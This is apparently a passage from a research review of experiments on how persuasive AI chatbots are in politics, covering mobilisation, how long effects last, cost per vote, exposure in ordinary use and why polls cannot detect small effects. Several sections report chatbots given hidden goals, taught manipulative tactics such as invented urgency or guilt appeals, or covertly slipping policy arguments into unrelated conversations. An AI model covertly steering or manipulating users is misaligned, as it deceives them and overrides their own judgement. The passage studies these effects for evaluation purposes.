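| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the chatbot that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. This narrowed the gap between the debaters and the chatbot but did not close it.

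Speed seems to explain most of the chatbots' lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied the coached debaters. The lead may therefore be specific to text. A canvasser can use tone of voice and physical presence, and a chatbot speaking aloud could not deliver 300 words in a second.

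### From opinions to actions

A changed rating on a scale matters politically only if it affects what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, voting reform and facial recognition. The chatbot did not reveal its aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

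The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effects on opinion and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Much of the chatbots' effect was therefore mobilisation, meaning that they got people to act on a view they already held.

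The evidence for a lack of correlation is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, and their effects on signing all fell between 16 and 24 points, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a ranking of models by how far they shift opinions may be a poor guide to how well they mobilise people.

The results for donations were similar to those for petitions. In the contest with expert persuaders, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a chatbot raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

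Signing a petition or giving up a few pence takes little effort, and people did it moments after the conversation. A vote usually comes later, in private, and after the other side has made its case. However, an action taken on the spot still stands after its persuasive effect fades, so a petition stays signed even if the signer forgets every argument for it.

### How long the effects last

Most of the experiments measured opinions and actions only straight after the conversation. The follow-ups that exist show substantial fading:

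| Experiment | Time since the conversation | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (GPT-4o) | one month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues (US presidential race) | more than a month | 26% to 34%, depending on the method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots' effect on opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders' effect on opinions | 5 to 10 months | 5%, indistinguishable from zero |
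| The same, effects on donations | about 4.5 months | nothing detectable |

The estimate of how much persuasion lasted in the American election study depends on the method used. The researchers mainly tested whether the participants who had moved furthest during the conversation were also the furthest from their starting point a month later. By this method, people kept an average of 34% of their initial change. But this is a correlation, and something other than the chatbot could have made some people move both times. The researchers think that unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. A more direct method, comparing the two randomly assigned groups again at follow-up, gave 26% of the original effect. That is about 0.75 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero with the number of people who returned. In simulations of a similar case, where a real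 effect had partly faded, the direct method detected it only 41% of the time.

The longest follow-up came after the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The remaining effect is small, but it is useful evidence that the original change was real, because participants who sometimes give the answer they think researchers want seem unlikely to still be doing so ten months later.

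These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants. Even so, the rate of fading matters for elections. If 14% of the effect lasted until polling day instead of 40%, the population-level effect in the earlier example would be 0.07 points instead of 0.2.

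One important exception to the fading is an experiment published in 2024, in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a chatbot's case against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by about 20%. The reduction had not shrunk two months later. It may have lasted because people seldom hear new arguments for their particular theory, while political news keeps arriving from both sides.

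### Manipulative tactics and their success

None of the results so far separates manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one version, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read one-sided cards, so the results measure the effect of the conversation relative to reading slanted material.

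The researchers recorded whether participants' initial beliefs grew stronger or reversed, then gave them chances to act on their beliefs. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the other experiments, they could ask to consult an adviser, or put bonus money into the investment or a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

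The model was most effective on investments, where both versions changed beliefs and got people to stake their bonus more often than the cards did. On public policy, both versions beat the cards at changing beliefs and gaining petition signatures, but not at raising donations. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief. Presenting the cards as reviews from a focus group may have made them unusually persuasive. Results from India differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply to another.

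The team used another language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ clearly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on public policy.

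Several explanations are plausible. Some tactics may cancel others out. Participants changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on participants' surroundings. These correlations were mostly weak, and they don't show that appealing to fear makes the model less persuasive, because the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Ordinary arguments may also have produced most of the change in both versions, as the research on factual claims suggests, so the tactics added little. Finally, the tactics could have a small extra effect that these experiments didn't detect.

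An evaluator therefore cannot use the frequency of manipulation to estimate its success, or its success to estimate its frequency. The frequency still matters as a measure of process harm.

### Tests that leave out the person being persuaded

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers have also used cheaper tests. In one, raters score how persuasive a text seems. OpenAI reported such a test in the system card for its o1 model, a report published alongside the model in 2024. The company took discussions from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it, and human raters scored replies by the model and by Reddit users. OpenAI put the model between the 80th and 90th percentile of human writers, meaning that a reply from the model had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of seeming more persuasive than a human one.

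This percentile can't be converted into a change of opinion. If the typical Reddit reply changes nobody's mind, a model could rank above 90% of replies without changing anyone's mind. The raters were also judging an argument aimed at someone else. They did not necessarily hold the opinion being challenged, and nobody measured their beliefs before and after. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that how much people like a message often correlates with how much it persuades them, but making a message more likeable does not necessarily change more minds.

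The petition experiments show that such judgements can mislead even when they come from the people being persuaded. Participants rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Across conditions, these ratings were closely correlated with the effect on opinions (0.87) but unrelated to the effect on signing (−0.15). Evaluators can therefore find out whether ratings predict an outcome only by measuring that outcome in people. OpenAI had done this for an earlier model, GPT-4o, by surveying participants' opinions.

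The other cheap test replaces the voter with an AI model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, some language models played voters while others tried to change their choices. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations overnight without the risk of misleading a real person. But the test measures only how a model's answers change while it plays a voter. A simulated voter reads every word, has no friends or party to influence it afterwards, and may change its choice because its developer trained it to be agreeable.

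There is some direct evidence that simulated people behave differently from real ones. The manipulative tactics appeared more often in the artificial conversations that Akbulut and colleagues generated to enlarge their dataset than in conversations with real participants. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people interact with the model. A simulation could still help researchers choose which models or instructions to test on people, if they first showed that it predicted the results of past experiments.

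### What the experiments hold fixed

Experiments with real participants measure changes in people, but under conditions that the researchers control. Participants are paid, which gives them a reason to finish the study, whereas most people who see an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot ignore it. Those who volunteer may also be easier to persuade. In the Canadian election experiment, people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. If Prolific's members trust AI more than the public does, the results overstate how much the same conversation would persuade an average voter.

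A second difference between these tests and everyday use is how much attention people pay. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges and kept participants in the browser window, partly to stop them looking up the invented organisations. At home, people can check a claim, get interrupted or close the chat. Participants in the *Levers* experiments could stop after two exchanges but usually continued for several more. This suggests they were interested, though they had already set the time aside.

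The researchers also chose the topics. For the first *Levers* experiment, they picked issues with moderate public support so that opinions could move in either direction. Campaigns can't choose their issues so freely. In ordinary use, the person usually picks the topic, and it is seldom politics. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them wary.

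Finally, nearly all the results come from single sessions in which no opponent replies. In real campaigns, opponents argue back, which would shrink the effect. Repetition could enlarge it, but few researchers have tested this. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is an exception, though it tested covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. A one-session test of open persuasion cannot show whether a tenth conversation would persuade a person as much as the first, or whether they would have heard all the arguments by then.

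## How much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use?

Probably very little AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use so far. People seldom discuss politics with chatbots, and their conversations offer few natural openings for a chatbot to raise a political topic unprompted. In an eight-week field experiment, covert arguments from an everyday assistant moved opinions about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. However, political use rises sharply around elections, and people are more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in contests that get little attention.

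### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began blatantly inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve by doing this subtly to people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

The researchers built a platform with most of the features of a commercial chatbot, including web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the platform for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that it would become familiar. Participants' average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

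In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 people who had stayed active into three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. A covert group of 1,422 got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income. The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

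The chatbot had hidden instructions to wait for a conversation that already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation. A second AI model checked whether each insertion read naturally, and the software deleted forced-sounding closing paragraphs before the participant saw them.

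The researchers chose basic income partly because it is easy to bring up. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform and economic problems another 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the top of the daily digest and, a week later, a set of suggested conversations about money and the economy. All three groups got these additions, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned at least once.

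By the final survey, the covert arguments had moved opinions by the 0.034 SD mentioned earlier, which is barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation. On a ballot, the covert chatbot would have changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 21 for the open conversation.

Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up, but this is weak evidence because most of the covert group had not yet encountered the topic when they answered most of those surveys. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the study ended, but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

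### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. The arguments reached only about half the group, which halved the average effect. The people they did reach moved by an estimated 0.068 SD, about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. That estimate assumes that the covert instructions affected nobody else.

One reason is that the arguments were very short. In a typical conversation where the covert chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words. The average member of the covert group had 2.2 such conversations, or roughly 120 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 words in the single open conversation. "Eight weeks of persuasion" therefore describes the experiment's length better than the amount of persuasion people received.

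The covert effect may also have been smaller because it had time to fade. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but it measured the covert effect days or weeks after most of the arguments. Among people who had a conversation suited to the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the estimate for those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure but still well under half the open conversation's effect. The researchers did not randomly choose who had such a conversation, so the higher estimate is only suggestive evidence of fading.

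The models could persuade people. In a test before the launch, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, which participants could also choose.

Velez and colleagues also ran a pilot during the familiarisation period, which may be more informative about biased chatbots than the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half the participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The slanted chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

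That is about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, although the topics and comparison groups differed. It suggests that a hidden slant can work reasonably well when the conversation is already about the topic. A company that wanted to influence an election covertly could slant its answers to people who asked about the candidates, without needing to bring up politics in unrelated conversations.

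How well the arguments fit the conversation also seems to have mattered. The chatbot worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, and its arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. The covert effect was 0.057 SD on opponents of basic income and 0.022 SD on supporters. Supporters were not simply harder to persuade, since they moved more than opponents in the open conversation.

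More openings did not lead to a detectably larger effect. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the covert chatbot would have an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move further. Repetition could still have an effect. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

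### Suspicion among users

Although the covert group did not know about the hidden instructions, they agreed more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each).

This is the trade-off mentioned earlier, in which a company that argues more forcefully may lose users. The open conversation fits this, since participants rated it 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them. Both the persuasive effect and the suspicion were roughly ten times as large as with the covert chatbot.

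The evidence that users would leave is weaker. The covert group's trust in the platform and the number of messages they sent did not fall detectably. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave participants a reason to stay that ordinary customers lack. On the other hand, people who have years of history with an assistant may tolerate some bias before they switch.

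### Which way the experiment might mislead

Several features of the study probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in practice. Few Americans have settled views on basic income, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate would be harder to change. The payments kept people using the chatbot, and the changes to the platform increased exposure. Velez and colleagues estimate that it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach as many people without those changes.

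Other features of the study suggest that persuasion could be stronger in ordinary use. The instructions allowed only a sentence or two, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade, although such training had made chatbots more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments. The chatbot also pushed one policy, whereas a company could tilt its answers on many subjects towards one party. Participants had only four weeks to come to trust the assistant. They also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard.

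The sample is also a problem, although it is hard to say in which direction it biases the results. Fewer than one in 1,000 people invited enrolled. Participants were more Democratic than the electorate, and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states. Frequent voters may have firmer opinions than most people, but people who agree to try an unknown chatbot for three months may trust AI more.

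The experiment is therefore good evidence that quietly inserting brief arguments into unrelated conversations is an inefficient way to change minds. It is much weaker evidence about people who raise politics themselves, or about campaigns that seek people out.

### What it costs to reach a voter

Campaigns have to pay for people's attention, so one way to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning is by cost per vote gained. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbot persuasion cost $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertising.

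If a chatbot conversation outside a study had the same lasting effect as one inside it, about 5 percentage points, every 20 conversations would gain one vote. Recruiting someone through Prolific cost about $2.39 per conversation, including the cost of running the model, or $48 per vote. The estimated cost per vote was $53 with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk, and $74 with one that offered nothing.

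A video also had a lasting effect of about 5 points in their experiment, but for video the team greatly reduced the estimate. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain outside a study, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used 1% because real campaigns usually have very small effects. An advertiser would then gain one vote for every 2,000 showings, which costs $100 at $50 per 1,000 showings.

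The chatbot's advantage depends entirely on treating the two so differently. With the median expert's figure of 14%, a vote gained by video would cost about $7. A 50% discount to the chatbot's effect would raise its cost per vote to between $96 and $148. Some discount is surely right, since Chen and colleagues found that people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than participants on Prolific. The chatbot's discount should be smaller than the video's, because a person who chooses to reply to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. Nobody knows how much smaller it should be.

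Newer models change the estimate less than these assumptions do. When the team repeated the comparison on immigration in August 2025, chatbots had about 1.5 times the immediate effect of a video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per vote would fall by a third, to roughly $32–$49.

The cheapest votes would also run out quickly. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes even by the lowest estimate of the video's effect, or nearly 300,000 by the median estimate.

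None of this applies to a company whose chatbot people already use, because it does not have to buy their attention. Its influence is limited by how often they raise a subject on which the chatbot could influence them.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave figures for Election Day. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used data that Anthropic had released on conversations in April and May. Velez and colleagues counted conversations about the midterms on their own platform.

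| Chatbot and period (2026) | What counted | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, April and May | politics and public records as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| Claude, late September | anything touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, late September | elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, late September | asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
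| Claude, Election Day | politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Claude, Election Day | elections or voting | over 5% |
| The experimental platform, August to September | a message with words related to the midterms | 0.74% |

Most of the variation comes from definitions. The 5.75% figure includes students researching public policy and people trying to use a government service, and it counts any conversation that touches on such a subject. The Free Systems analysis assigns each conversation one main topic, so a chat that moves from a news story to a recipe might not count as political. By that measure, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The broad figure suits an evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot could slant an answer about public affairs, while the narrowest suits someone interested in voting advice.

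A topic can also appear in a small share of conversations and still reach a large share of people. In the covert group, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, but 60% of participants encountered it because each person had about 65 conversations in eight weeks. Similarly, a topic that makes up 0.5% of conversations could reach a large minority of regular users within a few months, or it could come mostly from a few enthusiasts. The published shares are not enough to tell which.

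Elections increase political use of AI. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. In the May states, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in the others. Free Systems estimated that the primaries increased the share by about 20%. Only two of 210 topics showed a larger increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Free Systems predicted that politics would reach about 0.7% of conversations in the autumn. In Anthropic's later figures, which use a different definition, the share of conversations about elections or voting rose roughly tenfold between late September and Election Day.

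Most of these conversations are requests for information. In the spring data, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The rest could still be harmful, since factual claims can persuade too, but most people are not asking to be told how to vote, and nobody instructed Claude to change their minds. The figures in the table measure opportunities for persuasion rather than persuasion itself.

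Surveys give larger numbers because they count people. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and about half said they used chatbots. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), about 42% of those users used them to search for information, which would be about a fifth of all adults. States United's *AI and Elections* instead reports the figure as about four in ten adults, twice as many people.

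Survey questions specifically about politics give lower figures. In a May survey of 1,892 registered voters reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, and young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan this. The survey measured plans rather than actual use, and someone who asks where to vote would count the same as someone who spends an evening comparing candidates.

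### Why exposure matters more than persuasiveness

In the previous section's tests, leading chatbots differed only moderately in how persuasive they were. In the November 2025 comparison, the strongest moved people 1.6 times as far as the weakest. Exposure varies far more. The share of Claude conversations about elections rose about tenfold in roughly six weeks, and even in September it was some 50 times the share that asked for a voting recommendation. No improvement in a model's arguments has come close to multiplying its effect by ten, let alone 50. The earlier essay on digital mass persuasion described the same pattern for social media.

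A fairly weak AI persuader that answers half a country's political questions could matter more than a highly persuasive one that few people choose to talk to. Velez and colleagues conclude that evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how well it persuades them.

The argument is limited because exposure cannot exceed 100%. Once most voters regularly consult chatbots about politics, further growth in the effect has to come from persuasiveness or repeated conversations. Exposure and persuasiveness also affect each other. The covert chatbot reached people who would never have agreed to a debate about basic income, but only with arguments so brief that they had little effect.

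Who is exposed also matters. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be those who follow it most closely, whose opinions are hardest to change. That is plausible for arguments about national news, but less so for help with a ballot. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in lower-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Exposure may therefore be concentrated in the contests where a conversation has the most influence.

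### How exposure could grow

People who expect serious harm can accept these figures but argue that they describe an early stage. Voters are beginning to use chatbots for research that they once did themselves or skipped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Californian Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded the ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. NPR described a West Virginian who spent hours going through every race with ChatGPT. Both voters were undecided and asked for help, unlike people who hear about basic income from a chatbot that raises it unprompted.

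ChatGPT told the West Virginian it should not tell him how to vote, but McQue reported that chatbots do recommend candidates. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may also select information that reinforces the way a person already leans, making them more confident without teaching them much. An experiment that measures only movement towards an assigned side would miss this, because Democrats and Republicans would move in opposite directions.

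Campaigns can also try to influence a chatbot's answers without the cooperation of the company that runs it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points, in the hope of more favourable answers. People may also read AI-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot. The researchers who ran the May survey expected far more voters to come across election information in the AI summaries on search pages than to ask a chatbot for it.

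Campaigns could also run openly persuasive chatbots. The main obstacle is getting people to talk to them, as the low response to the advertisements on Meta showed. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine being contacted by a person or an AI representing a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. People rated the AI as less acceptable, by more than half a point on a seven-point scale, and said they would be more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Yet they were about as willing to take part with an AI as with a human.

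That result measures what people say they would do, which is often a poor guide to what they do. It does suggest that people are about as reluctant to engage with chatbots as with human campaigners. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI, so chatbots might reach some voters whom canvassers cannot.

A campaign can put AI-written text in front of people who would never open a chatbot, though the text still has to compete for their attention. In the *Levers* experiments, a 200-word text had about two thirds of the effect of a chat with the same model. Usage data capture little of the exposure to such text, because one conversation can produce a message that a million people read. Anthropic found that only about 0.002% of the September conversations broke its rules on election integrity. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure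 how many people saw the resulting messages, and it leaves out anyone who used a freely downloadable model.

The hardest case to judge is an assistant that someone uses for years. It would know the person's history and could return to a subject many times, and the person might come to trust it more than any news source. Velez and colleagues mention this possibility. Among the reasons to think that familiarity could increase persuasion, they cite a 2026 paper by Akbulut, Breuch and others on the long-term effects of personalised models. In their own experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but chance could easily explain the difference. Personalised arguments added little in the one-session tests, but it is unknown whether that would still be true after years of conversations, and four weeks of familiarisation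 is too short to find out.

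## Why do election results, polls and usage data not reveal the effect?

AI persuasion could change enough votes to decide a close election and still have an effect too small for any poll to detect. Election results have no sampling error, but they don't show how people would have voted without AI. Usage data show what people discuss with chatbots, but not whether the conversations change their votes.

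### How many people a study needs

Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two equal groups, try to persuade one, and then ask everyone a yes/no question on which opinion is about evenly split. The groups' answers would differ slightly even if the persuasion did nothing. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of people in each group.

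Researchers usually count an effect as real only if chance alone would produce a difference that large no more than 5% of the time. The difference then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% probability of seeing such a difference, the true effect has to be about 2.80 standard errors. Setting the effect equal to 2.80 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives:

**people needed in each group = 3.92 ÷ effect²**

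An effect of 1 percentage point counts as 0.01 in this formula. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed:

| True effect (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 21 (the open conversation about basic income) | about 90 |
| 10 | about 390 |
| 1 | about 39,000 |
| 0.5 | about 157,000 |
| 0.2 | about 980,000 |

Researchers can reduce these numbers somewhat, for instance by adjusting for people's earlier answers.

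The same reasoning gives a study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would detect with 80% probability. The covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues estimated a 1-point change in support for a basic income, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. The standard error was 1.36 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 3.8 points. A true effect of 2 points would decide many close elections, but the experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size on this question.

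Low exposure makes the effect much harder to detect. If only a share c of a group has a persuasive conversation, the group's average effect shrinks in proportion, and the number of people needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1/c². If everyone is exposed, a study needs about 390 people per group to detect a 10-point effect. If only 5% are exposed, the average effect is half a point and the study needs 400 times as many people, or about 157,000 per group. Fewer than 8,000 of them would have a conversation, and the rest would add chance variation but no effect.

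Real exposure can be lower still. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, and only about 0.9% of the people who saw the advertisement had a conversation with it. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 points, an experiment comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who did not would need about 20 million people in each group to detect the effect.

Advertisers have faced the same problem for years, even though they can record every purchase. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertisements. In a typical campaign, an advertisement that earned a healthy 25% return would raise sales by $0.35 per person, while the standard deviation (SD) of sales between people was $75. That effect is 0.0047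 SD, close to a 0.2-percentage-point effect on an evenly split vote (0.004 SD).

An experiment with two million people would usually detect that campaign's effect, but one with 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time. Small studies can also mislead when they do find an effect, because only overestimates are large enough to be statistically significant. In the 200,000-person example, any significant result would exaggerate the true effect by at least about 60%.

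*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) reports that in the typical experiment, the plausible range for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even could have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit. Companies kept spending billions on advertising despite this uncertainty, so neither heavy spending on AI persuasion nor the lack of a measured effect would show whether it works.

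### Polling errors and winning margins

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on a candidate's support and about 6 points on the lead in a two-way race. Larger polls reduce this chance error but not other kinds of error. Since 1998, American polls taken in the last three weeks before an election have missed the final margin by an average of 5.1 points, according to Good Morning America.

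Averaging many polls does not solve the problem, because polls of the same election tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) explains that this is partly because pollsters struggle to reach the same kinds of people. In 2024, polls in the final two weeks overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points, according to *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. If 0.2% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.4 points, about a seventh of that error.

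*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) shows how such errors arise even in a very large survey. The 2024 Cooperative Election Study interviewed 60,000 American adults, matched to the population on characteristics such as gender and race. Trump voters were still slightly less likely to take part. The correlation between taking part and voting for Trump was only −0.0044, but it had a large effect on the survey's estimate because the survey reached a tiny fraction of the population.

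Chooi calculates a survey's error by multiplying this correlation by √((1−f)/f) and by the standard deviation of the answers, where f is the share of the population surveyed. In Texas, the survey interviewed 4,222 people and about 11.4 million voted, so f was about 0.00037 and √((1−f)/f) was about 52. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a correlation of −0.0044 produces an error of about 11 percentage points. The Texas sample was about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people.

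Published polls are much more accurate than this, because pollsters weight their samples to correct for the people they miss. Chooi used the data without those weights, and some of the error came from including people who didn't vote. But weighting relies on assumptions about people who did not answer, and a pollster learns how well it worked only after the election.

Polling error changes from one election to the next, so comparing polls over time would not reliably reveal an effect. AAPOR found that polls overstated Democratic margins by 3.1 points in 2016 and 4.6 in 2020, but overstated Republican margins by 0.6 points in 2022. A change in polling error can therefore look like a change in opinion several times larger than the likely effect of AI.

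Yet effects far smaller than polling error can decide elections. The table below uses official 2024 results, including those from the Clerk of the House of Representatives for Iowa and the certified Pennsylvania figures in Yost's *2024 Pennsylvania Polling*. The last column shows how many people an experiment would need in each group to detect enough vote switching to change the winner.

| Contest | Winner's lead (points) | Voters who would have had to switch | People needed in each group |
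| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa's 1st congressional district | 0.2 | 0.1% | about 4 million |
| Pennsylvania, Senate | 0.2 | 0.1% | about 4 million |
| Wisconsin, president | 0.9 | 0.4% | about 210,000 |
| Michigan, president | 1.4 | 0.7% | about 78,000 |
| Pennsylvania, president | 1.7 | 0.9% | about 54,000 |

In the Iowa district, the Republican won by 799 votes out of about 414,000. Even an experiment on every voter there would have had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.4 points, four times the share of voters who would have had to switch to change the winner. In the presidential race, Harris would have won if about 115,000 Trump voters in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania had switched to her.

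Most elections are not this close. When one is, many other small influences, such as the weather or a candidate's last advertisement, could also have decided it. These figures show that an undetectable effect could matter, but they are not evidence that AI had such an effect.

### Why an exact election result is not enough

Even an exact vote count cannot reveal the effect of AI persuasion, because there is no count from the same election without it to compare. MSI's *Close Enough?* (2022), a marketing institute's summary of a talk by the researcher Brett Gordon, describes the same problem in advertising, where nobody can both see and not see an ad at the same moment. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning people to groups when there are many people to divide, but a national election happens only once.

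A single election can be misleading about the effect of AI. In 2024, an average of 25 polls had Harris ahead by 1.6 points, and Trump won by 1.5. This 3-point error doesn't show that chatbots or deepfakes helped Trump, because polls also underestimated him in 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

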